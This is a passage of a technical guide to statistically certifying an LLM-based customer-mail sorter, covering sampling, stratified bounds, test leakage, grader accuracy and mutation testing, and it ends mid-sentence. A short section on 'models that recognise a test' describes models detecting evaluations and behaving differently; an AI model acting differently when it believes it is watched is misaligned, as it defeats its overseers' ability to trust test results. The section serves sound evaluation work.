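Zhou and colleagues estimate that, for their programming problems, repeating old problems is worthwhile once adding a new one takes more resources than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs per problem is best when adding one takes as much as about 88 runs. But repeats could narrow their confidence intervals by at most 23% for any model, and at most 14% for the median model.

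For the sorter, suppose that labelling a message costs 100 times as much as a run and that $r$ is 0.5. The formula then gives ten as the best number of runs per message. About 165 messages run ten times each would provide as much evidence as 299 messages run once, and would cost 40% less. This saving depends entirely on the assumed $r$. If the true value is 1, the bound from 165 messages is 1.8%, and the evidence doesn't support the team's claimed limit of 1%. If others will rely on the claim, the team should pay for the extra labels.

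A team whose model answers in a single token may not need repeats. Some interfaces report the probability of each possible token, and Miller recommends using these probabilities instead of sampled answers. One request would then show that the sorter had only a 73% chance of sending the double-charge message to billing, while 15 runs would give just an estimate of that chance. This doesn't work for models that reason before answering.

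So for a claim about new messages, the team should run each case once and use the remaining runs for new cases. It can use a small share of the runs to repeat some randomly chosen cases once or twice, which would reveal unstable messages and, if any runs fail, provide a value of $r$ for planning later tests. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half their problems were enough for a useful estimate.

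Repeats are more useful when no new cases are available or when the claim concerns a fixed list. If customers could choose only from the menu of 300 product names, and chose each equally often, running every name twice without a failure would halve the bound from 1% to 0.5%, because there would be no other inputs. The same applies to a set of old failures that the team wants to keep from recurring.

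*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide the runs in that situation. Its main example estimates a model's average score over five planned runs of each of 880 coding tasks, using only 1,100 runs. The method runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. One run per task may give exactly the right average, but it can't show whether the other four runs would have agreed. The 220 repeated tasks provide evidence of how often runs agree, and if few of the pairs disagree, the interval can be narrower. For 15 of the 16 model configurations tested, this method gave narrower intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

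## Choosing cases that represent real use and are new to the component

The team now plans to run about 300 different messages once each. If they all pass, the 1% bound applies only to the kind of messages the team sampled. Suppose 30% of customers write by email, the rest use a form on the company's website, and the team takes all its cases from the form. The sorter could misroute every email, 600 messages a day, and the test result would be the same.

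The messages also have to be new to the sorter. If the team has adjusted the prompt until a particular set of messages passes, those passes are weak evidence of how often the sorter fails on other messages.

### Sampling from the operational profile

The operational profile depends on the users, so the same sorter could fail on 1% of inputs at one company and 5% at another whose customers write differently. Random inputs can't replace real ones. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) gives the example of a program that reads radar signals. Real signals have so much structure that uniformly random data would almost never resemble one, so a tester should use recorded or live signals.

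For the sorter, the equivalent is the mail log. The team can build its sample in five steps:

1. Choose a period long enough to include weekends, month-end bills and other regular variations, and list every channel through which mail arrives.
2. Number the messages and let a random number generator pick the sample.
3. Remove copies that the sorter would never receive, such as a message that the log saved again when a clerk forwarded it.
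4. Have someone choose the right queue for each message under the written rules, without seeing the sorter's answer.
5. Record every message left out and the reason.

Removing all near-duplicates in step 3 would change the profile. Suppose 5% of the mail is some version of "Where is my parcel?" and the sorter misroutes all of it. A random sample of 300 messages would contain about 15 of these. If the team first cut a quarter's 180,000 messages down to one copy of each, a sample of 300 would have only about a 0.2% chance of including the question. Near-duplicates do need to be removed from a suite that people or programs wrote, because ten rewordings of one complaint would otherwise count as ten cases.

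Exclusions can matter just as much when the limit is low. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that tell a language model to block attacks and leaks of confidential information. In two of their four datasets, the model provider's content filter rejected three of about 600 final test examples, and they left these out of the results. Three exclusions make little difference when the limits are 10% to 30%. But if the filter rejected three of the sorter's 300 messages, those customers' messages would not reach any queue. Counting the three as failures raises the upper bound from 1.0% to about 2.6%.

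A random draw from the log contains each kind of message in roughly the right proportion. A team that wants to know the proportions has to sort the logged messages into categories and count the messages in each. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, and advise updating the counts as new logs arrive because traffic changes.

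### What each kind of case can show

Most teams don't start with a random sample. They write some cases themselves, add messages that went wrong in the past, and perhaps ask a language model to invent more. Each kind of case supports a different claim when everything passes:

| Source of the cases | What a full set of passes supports |
|---|---|
| Random sample of real mail | An upper bound on the failure rate for mail like that in the log |
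| Written by hand | The sorter handled the situations that the team thought of |
| Past failures | These known problems did not reappear in the test |
| Synthetic, drawn at random from a generator | An upper bound on the failure rate for messages from that generator |

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two approaches to testing by how reliable the program is after developers fix the faults the tests expose. "Debug testing" searches for faults to fix, while "operational testing" runs the program on the same distribution of inputs as real use. Neither approach always produces the more reliable program. Debug testing can find more failures and still leave the program less reliable than operational testing would, if the failures it finds are rare in use.

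Suppose the team's hand-written cases expose failures on ten kinds of unusual message, each making up 1 in 100,000 of the mail. Fixing all ten lowers the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points. A random sample might miss all ten but reveal a failure on one common phrasing that accounts for 0.5% of the mail, and fixing that would lower the failure rate by 50 times as much. Hand-written cases are still better for a rare message that could do serious harm, because the team can't wait for one to turn up by chance.

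Tests based on past failures are weak evidence about new failures. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) argue in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that once developers have corrected the faults a set of tests was written to find, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. This is slightly too strong for the sorter, since a change to the prompt can bring back an old failure.

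Synthetic cases are useful when no real ones exist, such as messages about a product not yet on sale. But a language model may write clearer and more polite complaints than customers do. The team could check whether this matters by comparing the sorter's failure rates on real and synthetic messages, though a team with enough real messages to do this has less need for synthetic ones.

### Testing every category

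The team's original 20 messages probably include two or three for each queue. This is *partition testing*, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into categories and tries a few from each. Hamlet and Taylor found that it is usually only slightly better at finding failures than picking inputs at random.

Suppose the mail consists of 50 equally common kinds of message, and the sorter misroutes every message of one kind, so its failure rate is 2%. One test of each kind is certain to reveal the problem, while 50 random messages would reveal it 64% of the time. This gap is close to the largest advantage that partition testing can have in Hamlet and Taylor's simplest model, where all categories are equally common. If the failures are instead spread evenly across the 50 kinds, both methods have a 64% chance of revealing one.

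In more varied simulations based on an earlier study, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 categories. Partition testing had a clear advantage only when the categories singled out inputs especially likely to fail. A category for Portuguese messages helps if the sorter has trouble with Portuguese, but the team has to suspect this before it can create the category.

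Hamlet and Taylor conclude that tests must follow the distribution of real use to estimate the failure rate. In his 1985 paper, Hamlet also objected to this approach because a large program may consist of many special cases, so good results in a busy part are no evidence about a part that people seldom use. The bound from a random sample does not assume that different parts behave alike, because it limits only the total failure rate. But the objection holds for rare categories. After 299 passes, the 1% bound still allows for a type of message that makes up just under 1% of the mail and fails every time.

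### Sampling where the model is unsure

Some methods choose cases that the model seems likely to get wrong, then adjust the estimate to account for that choice. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven sampling methods by adapting DeepSample, a framework for testing neural networks. They used a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It was wrong on 8% to 11% of the reviews, depending on the dataset.

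With 200 tests, simple random sampling found 16 to 23 failures on average. A method that was more likely to select reviews on which the model was least certain found 68 to 85. To estimate the overall failure rate from such a sample, the tester has to give less weight to reviews that were more likely to be selected. For example, a review with five times the usual chance of selection should count one-fifth as much.

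Random sampling was still among the most accurate methods for estimating how often the model was right. The stratified method, which grouped the reviews by the model's uncertainty, found 70 to 79 failures but gave the least accurate estimates. Stratified sampling can be very accurate if the tester weights each group by its size, so the poor estimates may come from how this version allocated its tests or combined their results.

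These methods would suit the sorter's team better for improving the prompt than for certifying it. The experiment tested only one small model, which failed about ten times as often as the team's limit allows. The methods also require a measure of the model's uncertainty, which many providers don't supply. Jawad and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface has no option to return token probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them.

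### Urgent messages

About 2% of the mail is urgent, so a random sample of 300 messages contains about six urgent ones. If all six pass, the upper bound on the failure rate for urgent messages is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} = 39\%.$$

The limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 urgent messages, or about 75 days of that traffic, so the team has to sample urgent messages separately. It treats urgent and ordinary messages as two *strata* and draws a random sample from each.

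Finding the urgent messages without making the test easier is the difficult part. If the team searches the log for words such as "fraud" and "dangerous", it will find the messages that are easiest to recognise. If that search finds 80% of the urgent messages, the sorter could classify 2,995 of those correctly and still miss every message in the other 20%. Using the sorter's own answers to select the sample would cause the same problem. People therefore have to pick out the urgent messages from an unfiltered stream of mail.

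To combine strata, the team weights each failure rate $p_h$ by that stratum's share of the mail, $w_h$:

$$\text{overall failure rate} = \sum_h w_h\, p_h.$$

Suppose the sorter misroutes 30 of 300 urgent messages and none of 300 ordinary ones. The raw failure rate in the test is 5%, but the weighted estimate is $0.02 \times 10\% = 0.2\%$.

Weighting matters even when every test passes. If 299 ordinary and 2,995 urgent messages all pass, and ordinary messages make up 98% of the mail, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 0.98%. Pooling all 3,294 passes without weighting would give 0.09%, which is too low because only 299 of those passes are for ordinary messages.

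No correction is necessary if the team samples each stratum in proportion to its share of the mail. In that case, the chance that every test passes is

$$\prod_h (1-p_h)^{n w_h} \le (1-p)^n,$$

where $p$ is the overall failure rate and $n$ the total number of tests. The sorter is no more likely to pass by luck than with a simple random sample, so the usual zero-failure bound still holds.

### Making several claims at once

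The team may also want to make a separate claim about each of the eight queues. Suppose the failure rate in every queue is exactly 1%, and the team tests 299 messages from each. Each queue has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests, so the chance that at least one does so by luck is about one in three. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of claims. Each queue then needs 505 passes instead of 299. Hamlet and Taylor describe a similar problem with partition testing, where one claim about the whole program becomes many claims about its parts, each needing stronger evidence.

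The correction is unnecessary if the team releases the sorter only when both the overall test and the urgent test pass. In that case, 299 passes on the overall test and 2,995 on the urgent test are enough, because a sorter that exceeds either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, and therefore of being released. If the team would publish either claim on its own whenever that test passed, it should allow for two chances of error. This raises the requirements to 368 random messages and 3,688 urgent ones, which would take 92 days.

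### Combining task types with HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same weighting to general-purpose language models in their HIP-LLM method. An evaluator divides the model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The method estimates the success rate in each subdomain, multiplies it by that subdomain's share of use and adds up the results, first for each domain and then for the whole model.

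The estimates are Bayesian, and subdomains in the same domain share a prior. If the model does well on one type of coding task, its estimated success rate on other types of coding task rises too, especially where there are few results. The method treats domains as independent of each other. The evaluator specifies a range of priors rather than a single one, and the method reports the resulting range of estimates.

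The mix of tasks can greatly affect the success rate. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 91% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55% of multiple-choice questions from school reading exams. Its weighted success rate is 87% if the exam questions make up 10% of use and 59% if they make up 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84% on the two sets, the same change lowers the rate only from 89% to 85%.

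These profiles were simulated, and most of the default weights were based on the sizes of the benchmark datasets rather than anyone's actual use. A further simulation with known success rates gives only limited evidence that an accurate profile matters. With 1,900 test results, the correct profile gave smaller errors than one based on dataset size, but with 19,000 it gave larger errors for every method compared, including HIP-LLM. All the errors were below 1.5 percentage points, probably because both profiles implied almost the same overall success rate.

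HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session. This suits the sorter, which handles every message separately, but not an agent that remembers earlier tasks, although an evaluator could treat a whole conversation as a single task. The shared prior is also risky for urgent messages because it would let passes on ordinary mail strengthen the claim about fraud reports, and the team has no evidence yet that the sorter handles the two equally well.

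### Tuning on the test cases

Suppose the team writes 20 versions of the prompt, and each version misroutes 10% of messages. Any one version has a 12% chance of passing all 20 test cases. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

$$1 - \left(1 - 0.9^{20}\right)^{20} \approx 93\%.$$

The team would probably end up with a version that has a perfect score and ten times the acceptable failure rate.

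Versions of the same prompt tend to fail on the same messages, so the real chance may be lower. If all 20 versions failed on exactly the same messages, the chance would be 12%. But the calculation assumes that the team writes each version without looking at earlier results. In practice, someone reads the failed cases and edits the prompt to fix them, which makes a perfect score more likely even if the sorter gets no better at sorting other messages. At the extreme, the team could paste the 20 messages and their correct queues into the prompt.

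### Separate cases for tuning and certification

Jawad and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly splitting each dataset into three parts. They use 20% of the examples to write and improve prompts, 60% to certify them and choose among them, and 20% for a final test. They aim to find a prompt that lets through as many harmless messages as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

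In the simpler of the two methods, a program writes 20 candidate prompts using only the tuning examples. It then uses the certification examples to calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each prompt's rate of missed attacks. Because any of the 20 candidates could meet the limit by luck, each bound uses only one-twentieth of the permitted chance of error. From the prompts that meet the limit, the program picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless messages. In 4 of 12 tests on attacks, no candidate met the limit, so the method returned no prompt.

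The other method, CRISP, uses certification results to guide the writing of new prompts. Normally this would turn the certification examples into tuning examples, so CRISP restricts how much the search can learn from them:

1. It calculates a bound from the tuning examples. If this exceeds the limit, it rejects the prompt without consulting the certification examples.
2. Otherwise, it calculates a bound from the certification examples. If the tuning bound is the more cautious of the two, the search learns only that the check succeeded.
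3. If the check fails, the search receives a rounded result, which uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the search stops.

CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 tests, and the share of missed attacks in each final test was within the limit. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 50 random divisions of one dataset, using limits of both 20% and 30%. The method certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 stayed within their limits in the final test. However, these limits are much looser than the sorter's. The guarantee has 90% confidence and can also fail if the mix of attacks or the model changes.

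The sorter's team can use a simpler procedure. It can try as many prompts as it likes on the tuning cases, pick one, and test it on 299 new messages. If the team instead tested all 20 prompts for certification and kept the option of choosing any that passed, the Bonferroni correction would raise the requirement to 597 messages. A separate final test is optional if the team certifies only one prompt, but it can catch mistakes such as a message that ended up in both the tuning and certification sets.

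Cases are *held out* only as long as nobody uses them to improve the component. If the sorter misroutes a certification message and someone reads that message and then edits the prompt, the whole set has influenced the new version. The team can keep those messages for tuning, but it needs new ones to certify the new version.

### Leaked cases

A case can also leak into the component without anyone noticing. Published test questions may appear in a model's training data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that models increasingly train on data similar to the benchmarks, which inflates their scores. Customer messages are usually private, so other kinds of leak are more likely for the sorter. A certification message might quote an earlier email that the team used as an example in the prompt. The log might also add the name of the correct queue to a message after a clerk handles it, giving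 the sorter a clue it would not have in live use.

Suppose 90 of the 300 passing messages leaked in this way and were certain to pass. Then only the other 210 provide evidence about new mail, so the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.4%. The team can make this correction only if it knows which messages leaked.

The safest certification cases are messages that arrive after the team has frozen the prompt and chosen the model. Neither the prompt nor the model's training data can contain them, although they may resemble older messages. Drawing about 11 messages at random each day for four weeks would give a better sample than collecting enough in a single afternoon, because one afternoon's mail may not represent a whole quarter. Some will be close to messages the team used for tuning, and the team should keep these because the sorter will receive similar messages in normal use.

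### Models that recognise a test

Even new and representative messages can give a misleading result if the model behaves differently during a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can recognise evaluations, this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

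Many models seem able to tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. Given a random prompt of each kind, the classifier picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that their answers differ as a result.

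A model that only names a queue has little obvious reason to behave differently in a test, so the risk is probably small for the sorter. The risk is greater for an agent that can spend money or delete files. Adding test cases would not reduce it, because the model could recognise all of them. The team can make tests harder to recognise by sending real messages through the same software as live mail, with normal dates and order numbers and no label such as "test". The team can also copy a random sample of live messages and their answers for people to check afterwards, so that the model processes every message under normal conditions.

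## Checking whether the grader can recognise a failure

All the bounds so far assume that the grader detects every failure. A grader that passed every output would report 300 passes out of 300 no matter how many errors the sorter made.

So far, people have chosen the right queue for each test message, and a few lines of code have compared their choice with the sorter's. Suppose the team saves that labour by asking a second language model, the grader, whether each message went to the right queue. Two rates measure the grader's accuracy. The *detection rate* $s$ is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. The *false alarm rate* $f$ is the share of correct results that it marks as failures. In medicine, $s$ is called sensitivity and $1-f$ is called specificity.

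A grader's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it can recognise a failure. If the sorter misroutes 1% of messages, a grader that passes everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of the misrouted ones. Accepting wrong answers seems to be a common error. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as graders, it accounted for 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best models.

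### How missed failures change the bound

If the sorter fails with probability $p$, the grader flags a run with probability $ps + (1-p)f$. Without false alarms, the chance that it flags none of $n$ runs is $(1-ps)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s} \approx \frac{3}{ns}.$$

False alarms only make an unbroken run of passes less likely, so the bound also holds for a grader that raises some.

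| Detection rate | Upper bound after 300 passes | Passes needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 332 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,497 |

With a detection rate of 20%, the team's original 20 passes would give a bound of 70%.

Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a region is free of a disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives formulas for the number of animals to sample, all of which allow for a test that misses some infected animals.

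A single false alarm from the grader would fail a good sorter under a zero-failure plan, so a person should check every failure the grader flags. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, assumes a false alarm rate of zero because every positive result gets a full follow-up. Checking the flagged cases does not find the failures that the grader passed.

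A grader that never flags anything may also be broken. If it normally flags 3% of correct results by mistake, the chance that it would flag none of 300 correct results is about 1 in 9,000. A fault in the software that records its verdicts is a more likely explanation.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

When the grader does flag some runs, the team can work back from the share flagged, $q$, to an estimate of the failure rate. Solving $q = ps + (1-p)f$ for $p$ gives

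$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as graders. Suppose the grader flags 50 of 1,000 runs, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The estimated failure rate is $(0.05-0.02)/(0.80-0.02)$, or 3.8%. This means about 38 runs failed, of which the grader caught about 31, and it wrongly flagged about 19 others.

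If the grader flags nothing, the same formula gives −2.6%, which is impossible. With a false alarm rate of zero, it gives 0% whether the grader catches 99% of failures or 1%. The estimate is then useless, although the upper bound in the table still works if the team knows $s$.

The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak. With a detection rate $s$ of 30% and a false alarm rate $f$ of 25%, the estimated failure rate is 20% if the grader flags 26% of runs and 40% if it flags 27%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) therefore recommends reporting $s - f$ (Youden's J) with a confidence interval beside any corrected figure.

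### A quality gate that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured how much an automatic quality check missed in a commercial AI agent that takes food and drink orders. They tested the agent in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated conversations with five to nine customer turns each. An analyst then read the full transcripts, including the agent's calls to other software, and recorded a problem only if it recurred.

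In one batch, the analyst found nine recurring patterns, and the check had caught two of them (22%). In another, the check passed all 100 conversations, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them. The pooled catch rate across batches was about 18%.

Much of this failure came from the software around the grading model. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But the scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The pass/fail check didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

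Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing headings and connecting the scores to the final verdict. That might also stop many good conversations. Two people independently labelled 80 of the generated conversations and between them marked 16 (20%) as defective, while the model had written notes on 57% of the 220. If the two samples are comparable, more than half of the notes were probably false alarms.

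A detection rate of 0.2 shows how bad a grader can be, but other teams shouldn't use it in their own formulas. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it is the share of recurring patterns caught, while the correction needs the share of individual failures caught. They didn't measure the false alarm rate, and their generated conversations included more of the situations the check handled worst than real traffic would. The human reviewers missed defects too, so the true detection rate could be even lower.

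The sorter's team can rule out the most basic version of this problem in a few minutes by sending one obviously wrong result through the entire test software and checking whether the final report shows a failure.

### Grading known bad outputs

Measuring how often the grader detects failures requires known failures, and a suite in which every test passed has none. Teams usually create some by taking messages whose correct queue they know, substituting a wrong queue, and mixing these results with correct ones for the grader to mark. This tests only the grader, whereas seeding defects in the component tests the whole suite.

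Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested whether graders could recognise failures by AI agents that work with simulated hospital records. She took 193 records of correctly completed tasks and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Six language models then graded the correct and faulty versions separately. Fixed rules written in code also checked the faulty copies.

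| Planted error | Caught by the coded rules | Caught by a majority of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Unit of a dose or measurement changed | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types of error | 71% | 87% |

Given only the agent's final answer, the models flagged 56% of the correct records and could not distinguish them from faulty ones. With the full record, individual models detected 71% to 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct records. The models also sometimes identified an error but still passed the record. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the model's explanation mentioned that a reported value contradicted the record.

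Whether a grader recognises a failure also depends on the scoring rules. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, planted seven errors in separate copies of one project and had seven models grade each copy three times. The original averaged 95%. Replacing the real data with random numbers cut the average to 14%, because the rules required a zero for invented data and six of the seven models gave one. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave that copy 100%. The other six errors, including a wrong main finding in the headline, each left the average at 90% or higher. Small deductions may be fair under a detailed marking scheme, but with a pass mark of 85%, six of the seven faulty copies would pass on their average scores.

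A serious weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier to spot than real ones. A delivery complaint in the account access queue looks wrong to almost anyone. The sorter's real mistakes are more likely to involve messages such as "You charged me twice and now I can't log in". If the grader caught 95% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the bound after 300 passes would be 2.5%, but the team would report 1.0% using the planted-error rate. Ghafouri leaves naturally occurring errors to future work.

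The team can make the test harder by planting the second most plausible queue instead of a random one. Better still, it can use real mistakes from earlier drafts of the prompt or from a cheaper model. It should also check the detection rate for each kind of error, because an average depends on the mix of planted errors. If all the real errors in Ghafouri's setting were misreported values, the relevant detection rate for the majority vote would be 35%, not 87%.

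### Uncertainty about the detection rate

The team can only estimate $s$ from a limited number of bad outputs. A cautious way to allow for this is to split the permitted 5% chance of error equally between $s$ and the share of runs flagged. The team calculates a lower limit on $s$ and an upper limit on the share flagged, each at 97.5% confidence, then divides the upper limit by the lower one. After 300 runs without a flag, the upper limit on the share flagged is 1.22%.

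| Known bad outputs caught | Lower limit on the detection rate | Upper bound after 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 2.8% | 43% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% | 2.8% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% | 1.8% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% | 1.6% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% | 1.3% |

The first row uses the numbers from Zhang and colleagues' batch of nine patterns. If the grader had caught none of the bad outputs, the lower limit would be zero and the passes would give no bound.

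These limits cover only chance variation in the planted sample. However many errors the team plants, the limits don't account for the possibility that real failures are harder to detect than planted ones.

### Combining a grader with human labels

Several statistical methods use a small set of results that people have labelled to correct a much larger set that only the grader has marked. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed one to test whether a failure rate is below a limit $\alpha$:

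1. People label a small set of results, and the grader marks the same results. Comparing the two gives estimates of $s$ and $f$.
2. The limit on failures is converted into a limit on flags. A component whose failure rate is exactly $\alpha$ would have a share $\alpha' = f + (s-f)\alpha$ of its results flagged.
3. To allow for chance, the method lowers this limit to

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}},$$

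where $n_J$ is the number of results that only the grader marked, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and correct results in the human-labelled set.

4. The component passes if the grader flags a smaller share than $c$.

The chance of wrongly passing a bad component is about 5%, plus an error that shrinks as both sets grow. Feng and colleagues warn that this approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is tiny.

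Their main simulation uses a limit of 25%, but the method works poorly at the sorter's limit of 1%. Suppose the grader caught 40 of 50 bad results, wrongly flagged 5 of 250 correct ones, and then marked 10,000 new results. To pass, the sorter could have at most 1.3% of its new results flagged, down from 2.8% before the allowance for chance. But a grader with a 2% false alarm rate would flag about 2% of a perfect sorter's results, so that sorter would have almost no chance of passing. Giving it an even chance would take about 1,000 correct results with human labels, while the team could have certified the sorter directly with 299 labelled results.

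Checking the flags by hand works much better here. If the sorter misroutes 0.5% of the 10,000 messages, the grader will flag about 240, and people will confirm about 40 of those as real failures. Even with the cautious lower limit of 66% on the detection rate, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.8%. In the earlier calculation, a sorter this good needed about 2,550 labelled cases for a 90% chance of passing. The reduction in labelling depends on the grader catching real failures as often as planted ones.

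*Prediction-powered inference* estimates the failure rate without estimating $s$ and $f$. It takes the share of results the grader flags in the large set and subtracts the grader's average error in the human-labelled set. For example, suppose the grader flags 5% of 10,000 results, and in a random sample of 200 it flags 6% while people find failures in 4%. The grader overstates the failure rate by 2 percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for the large set is 3%.

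In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, treating 10% of the votes as known. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with a tuned version of prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. Maximum likelihood, which looks for the values of $p$, $s$ and $f$ that best explain all the labels together, did about as well as the tuned version.

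Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the human-labelled set to find plausible ranges for $s$ and $f$, then restrict maximum likelihood estimation to those ranges. This introduces a small bias but makes the results less variable. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped results by the grader's confidence. Errors in $f$ matter far more than errors in $s$ when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, an error of one percentage point in $f$ shifts the estimate 99 times as much as the same error in $s$.

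None of this helps with a suite that has no failures. If the people and the grader pass everything, prediction-powered inference estimates a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, as the normal approximation did. Adding planted failures to the human-labelled set makes the estimate worse, because the method works only if that set has the same failure rate as real use. If a sorter fails 1% of the time, the grader has $s$ of 80% and $f$ of 2%, and half of the labelled results are planted failures, the method estimates a failure rate near 12%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works with planted failures, because it uses failures only to measure $s$ and correct results only to measure $f$.

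It does require the grader to behave the same way on both sets. Fiedler found a case where the grader was much worse at judging one model's answers than another's. The two models answered biology questions, and the first was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Estimating the grader's error rates once and applying them to both models put the first model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. A team should therefore measure its grader on outputs from the component it is testing, or on very similar ones.

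Human labels are sometimes better used to score the test directly than to correct a model grader's results. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as graders of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for its corrected result to be more precise than a result based on the same number of human labels alone. One model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### When to use a code check

A code check is usually the better grader if someone can write down the correct result in advance. It can compare a queue name, a total or a database entry exactly, it gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can read its rule. A model is more useful for judging free text, where many answers could be right.

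Code checks still need testing on bad outputs, because they catch only what their authors thought of. Ghafouri's coded rules missed every wrong drug or test code, which the models caught easily. Failing any record flagged by either the rules or a majority of the models raised detection to 97%. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a suite of coded tests that its developers tried on 16 deliberately broken programs. The suite caught 15. The program it missed rearranged a list it should have left unchanged, and the only test for that fault used a list already in order.

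For the sorter, the original method of simply comparing its choices with human labels is hard to improve on, but the detection rate $s$ depends on the labels. If the person choosing the queues makes the same mistake as the sorter on 10% of its failures, $s$ is 90% and the bound after 300 passes is 1.1%. A second person can label some of the messages without seeing the first person's choices, and any disagreements will show where the routing rules are unclear.

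## Testing whether the suite is sufficient

There is no agreed standard for judging whether a test suite is sufficient. Teams usually conclude that theirs is once they have built it, checked its grader and seen every case pass. Huo and colleagues report that developers of AI agents use rules of thumb that differ from project to project, such as covering the edge cases they can think of. A more reliable approach is to treat "this suite is sufficient" as a claim and try to refute it.

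### What a sufficient suite would do

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some possible observation must be able to show a scientific theory to be false, and that no number of observations that agree with the theory can prove it. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) treats "this program is fault-free" as such a theory, which a failed test would refute. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, adds that a claim has passed a *severe* test only if the test would very probably have gone against the claim had it been false.

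For the sorter, a sufficient suite would have to make this prediction true:

> If the sorter's failure rate were 1% or more, at least one case in the suite would fail with at least 95% probability.

The original 20 cases don't meet this standard even in theory, because a sorter that misroutes 1% of messages passes 20 random cases 82% of the time. They are a severe test of a weaker claim, that the failure rate is below 20%, because a sorter that misroutes 20% or more of messages would almost certainly fail at least one case.

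In theory, 299 random messages are enough for the 1% limit, but a perfect score doesn't show whether the cases represent the mail or whether the grader detects failures. The team can look for gaps by deliberately adding faults to the sorter, drawing new messages, changing messages in ways that have a known effect, and asking someone to search for failures.

### Seeding defects

Since the 1970s, programmers have checked their tests with *mutation testing*. They make copies of a program, each with one small fault, and run the tests on every copy. The faulty copies are *mutants*, a suite *kills* a mutant when a test notices the fault, and the share of mutants killed is the *mutation score*. In a component built on a language model, the fault can be in the prompt, the model or the input as well as in the code. For the sorter, the procedure could be:

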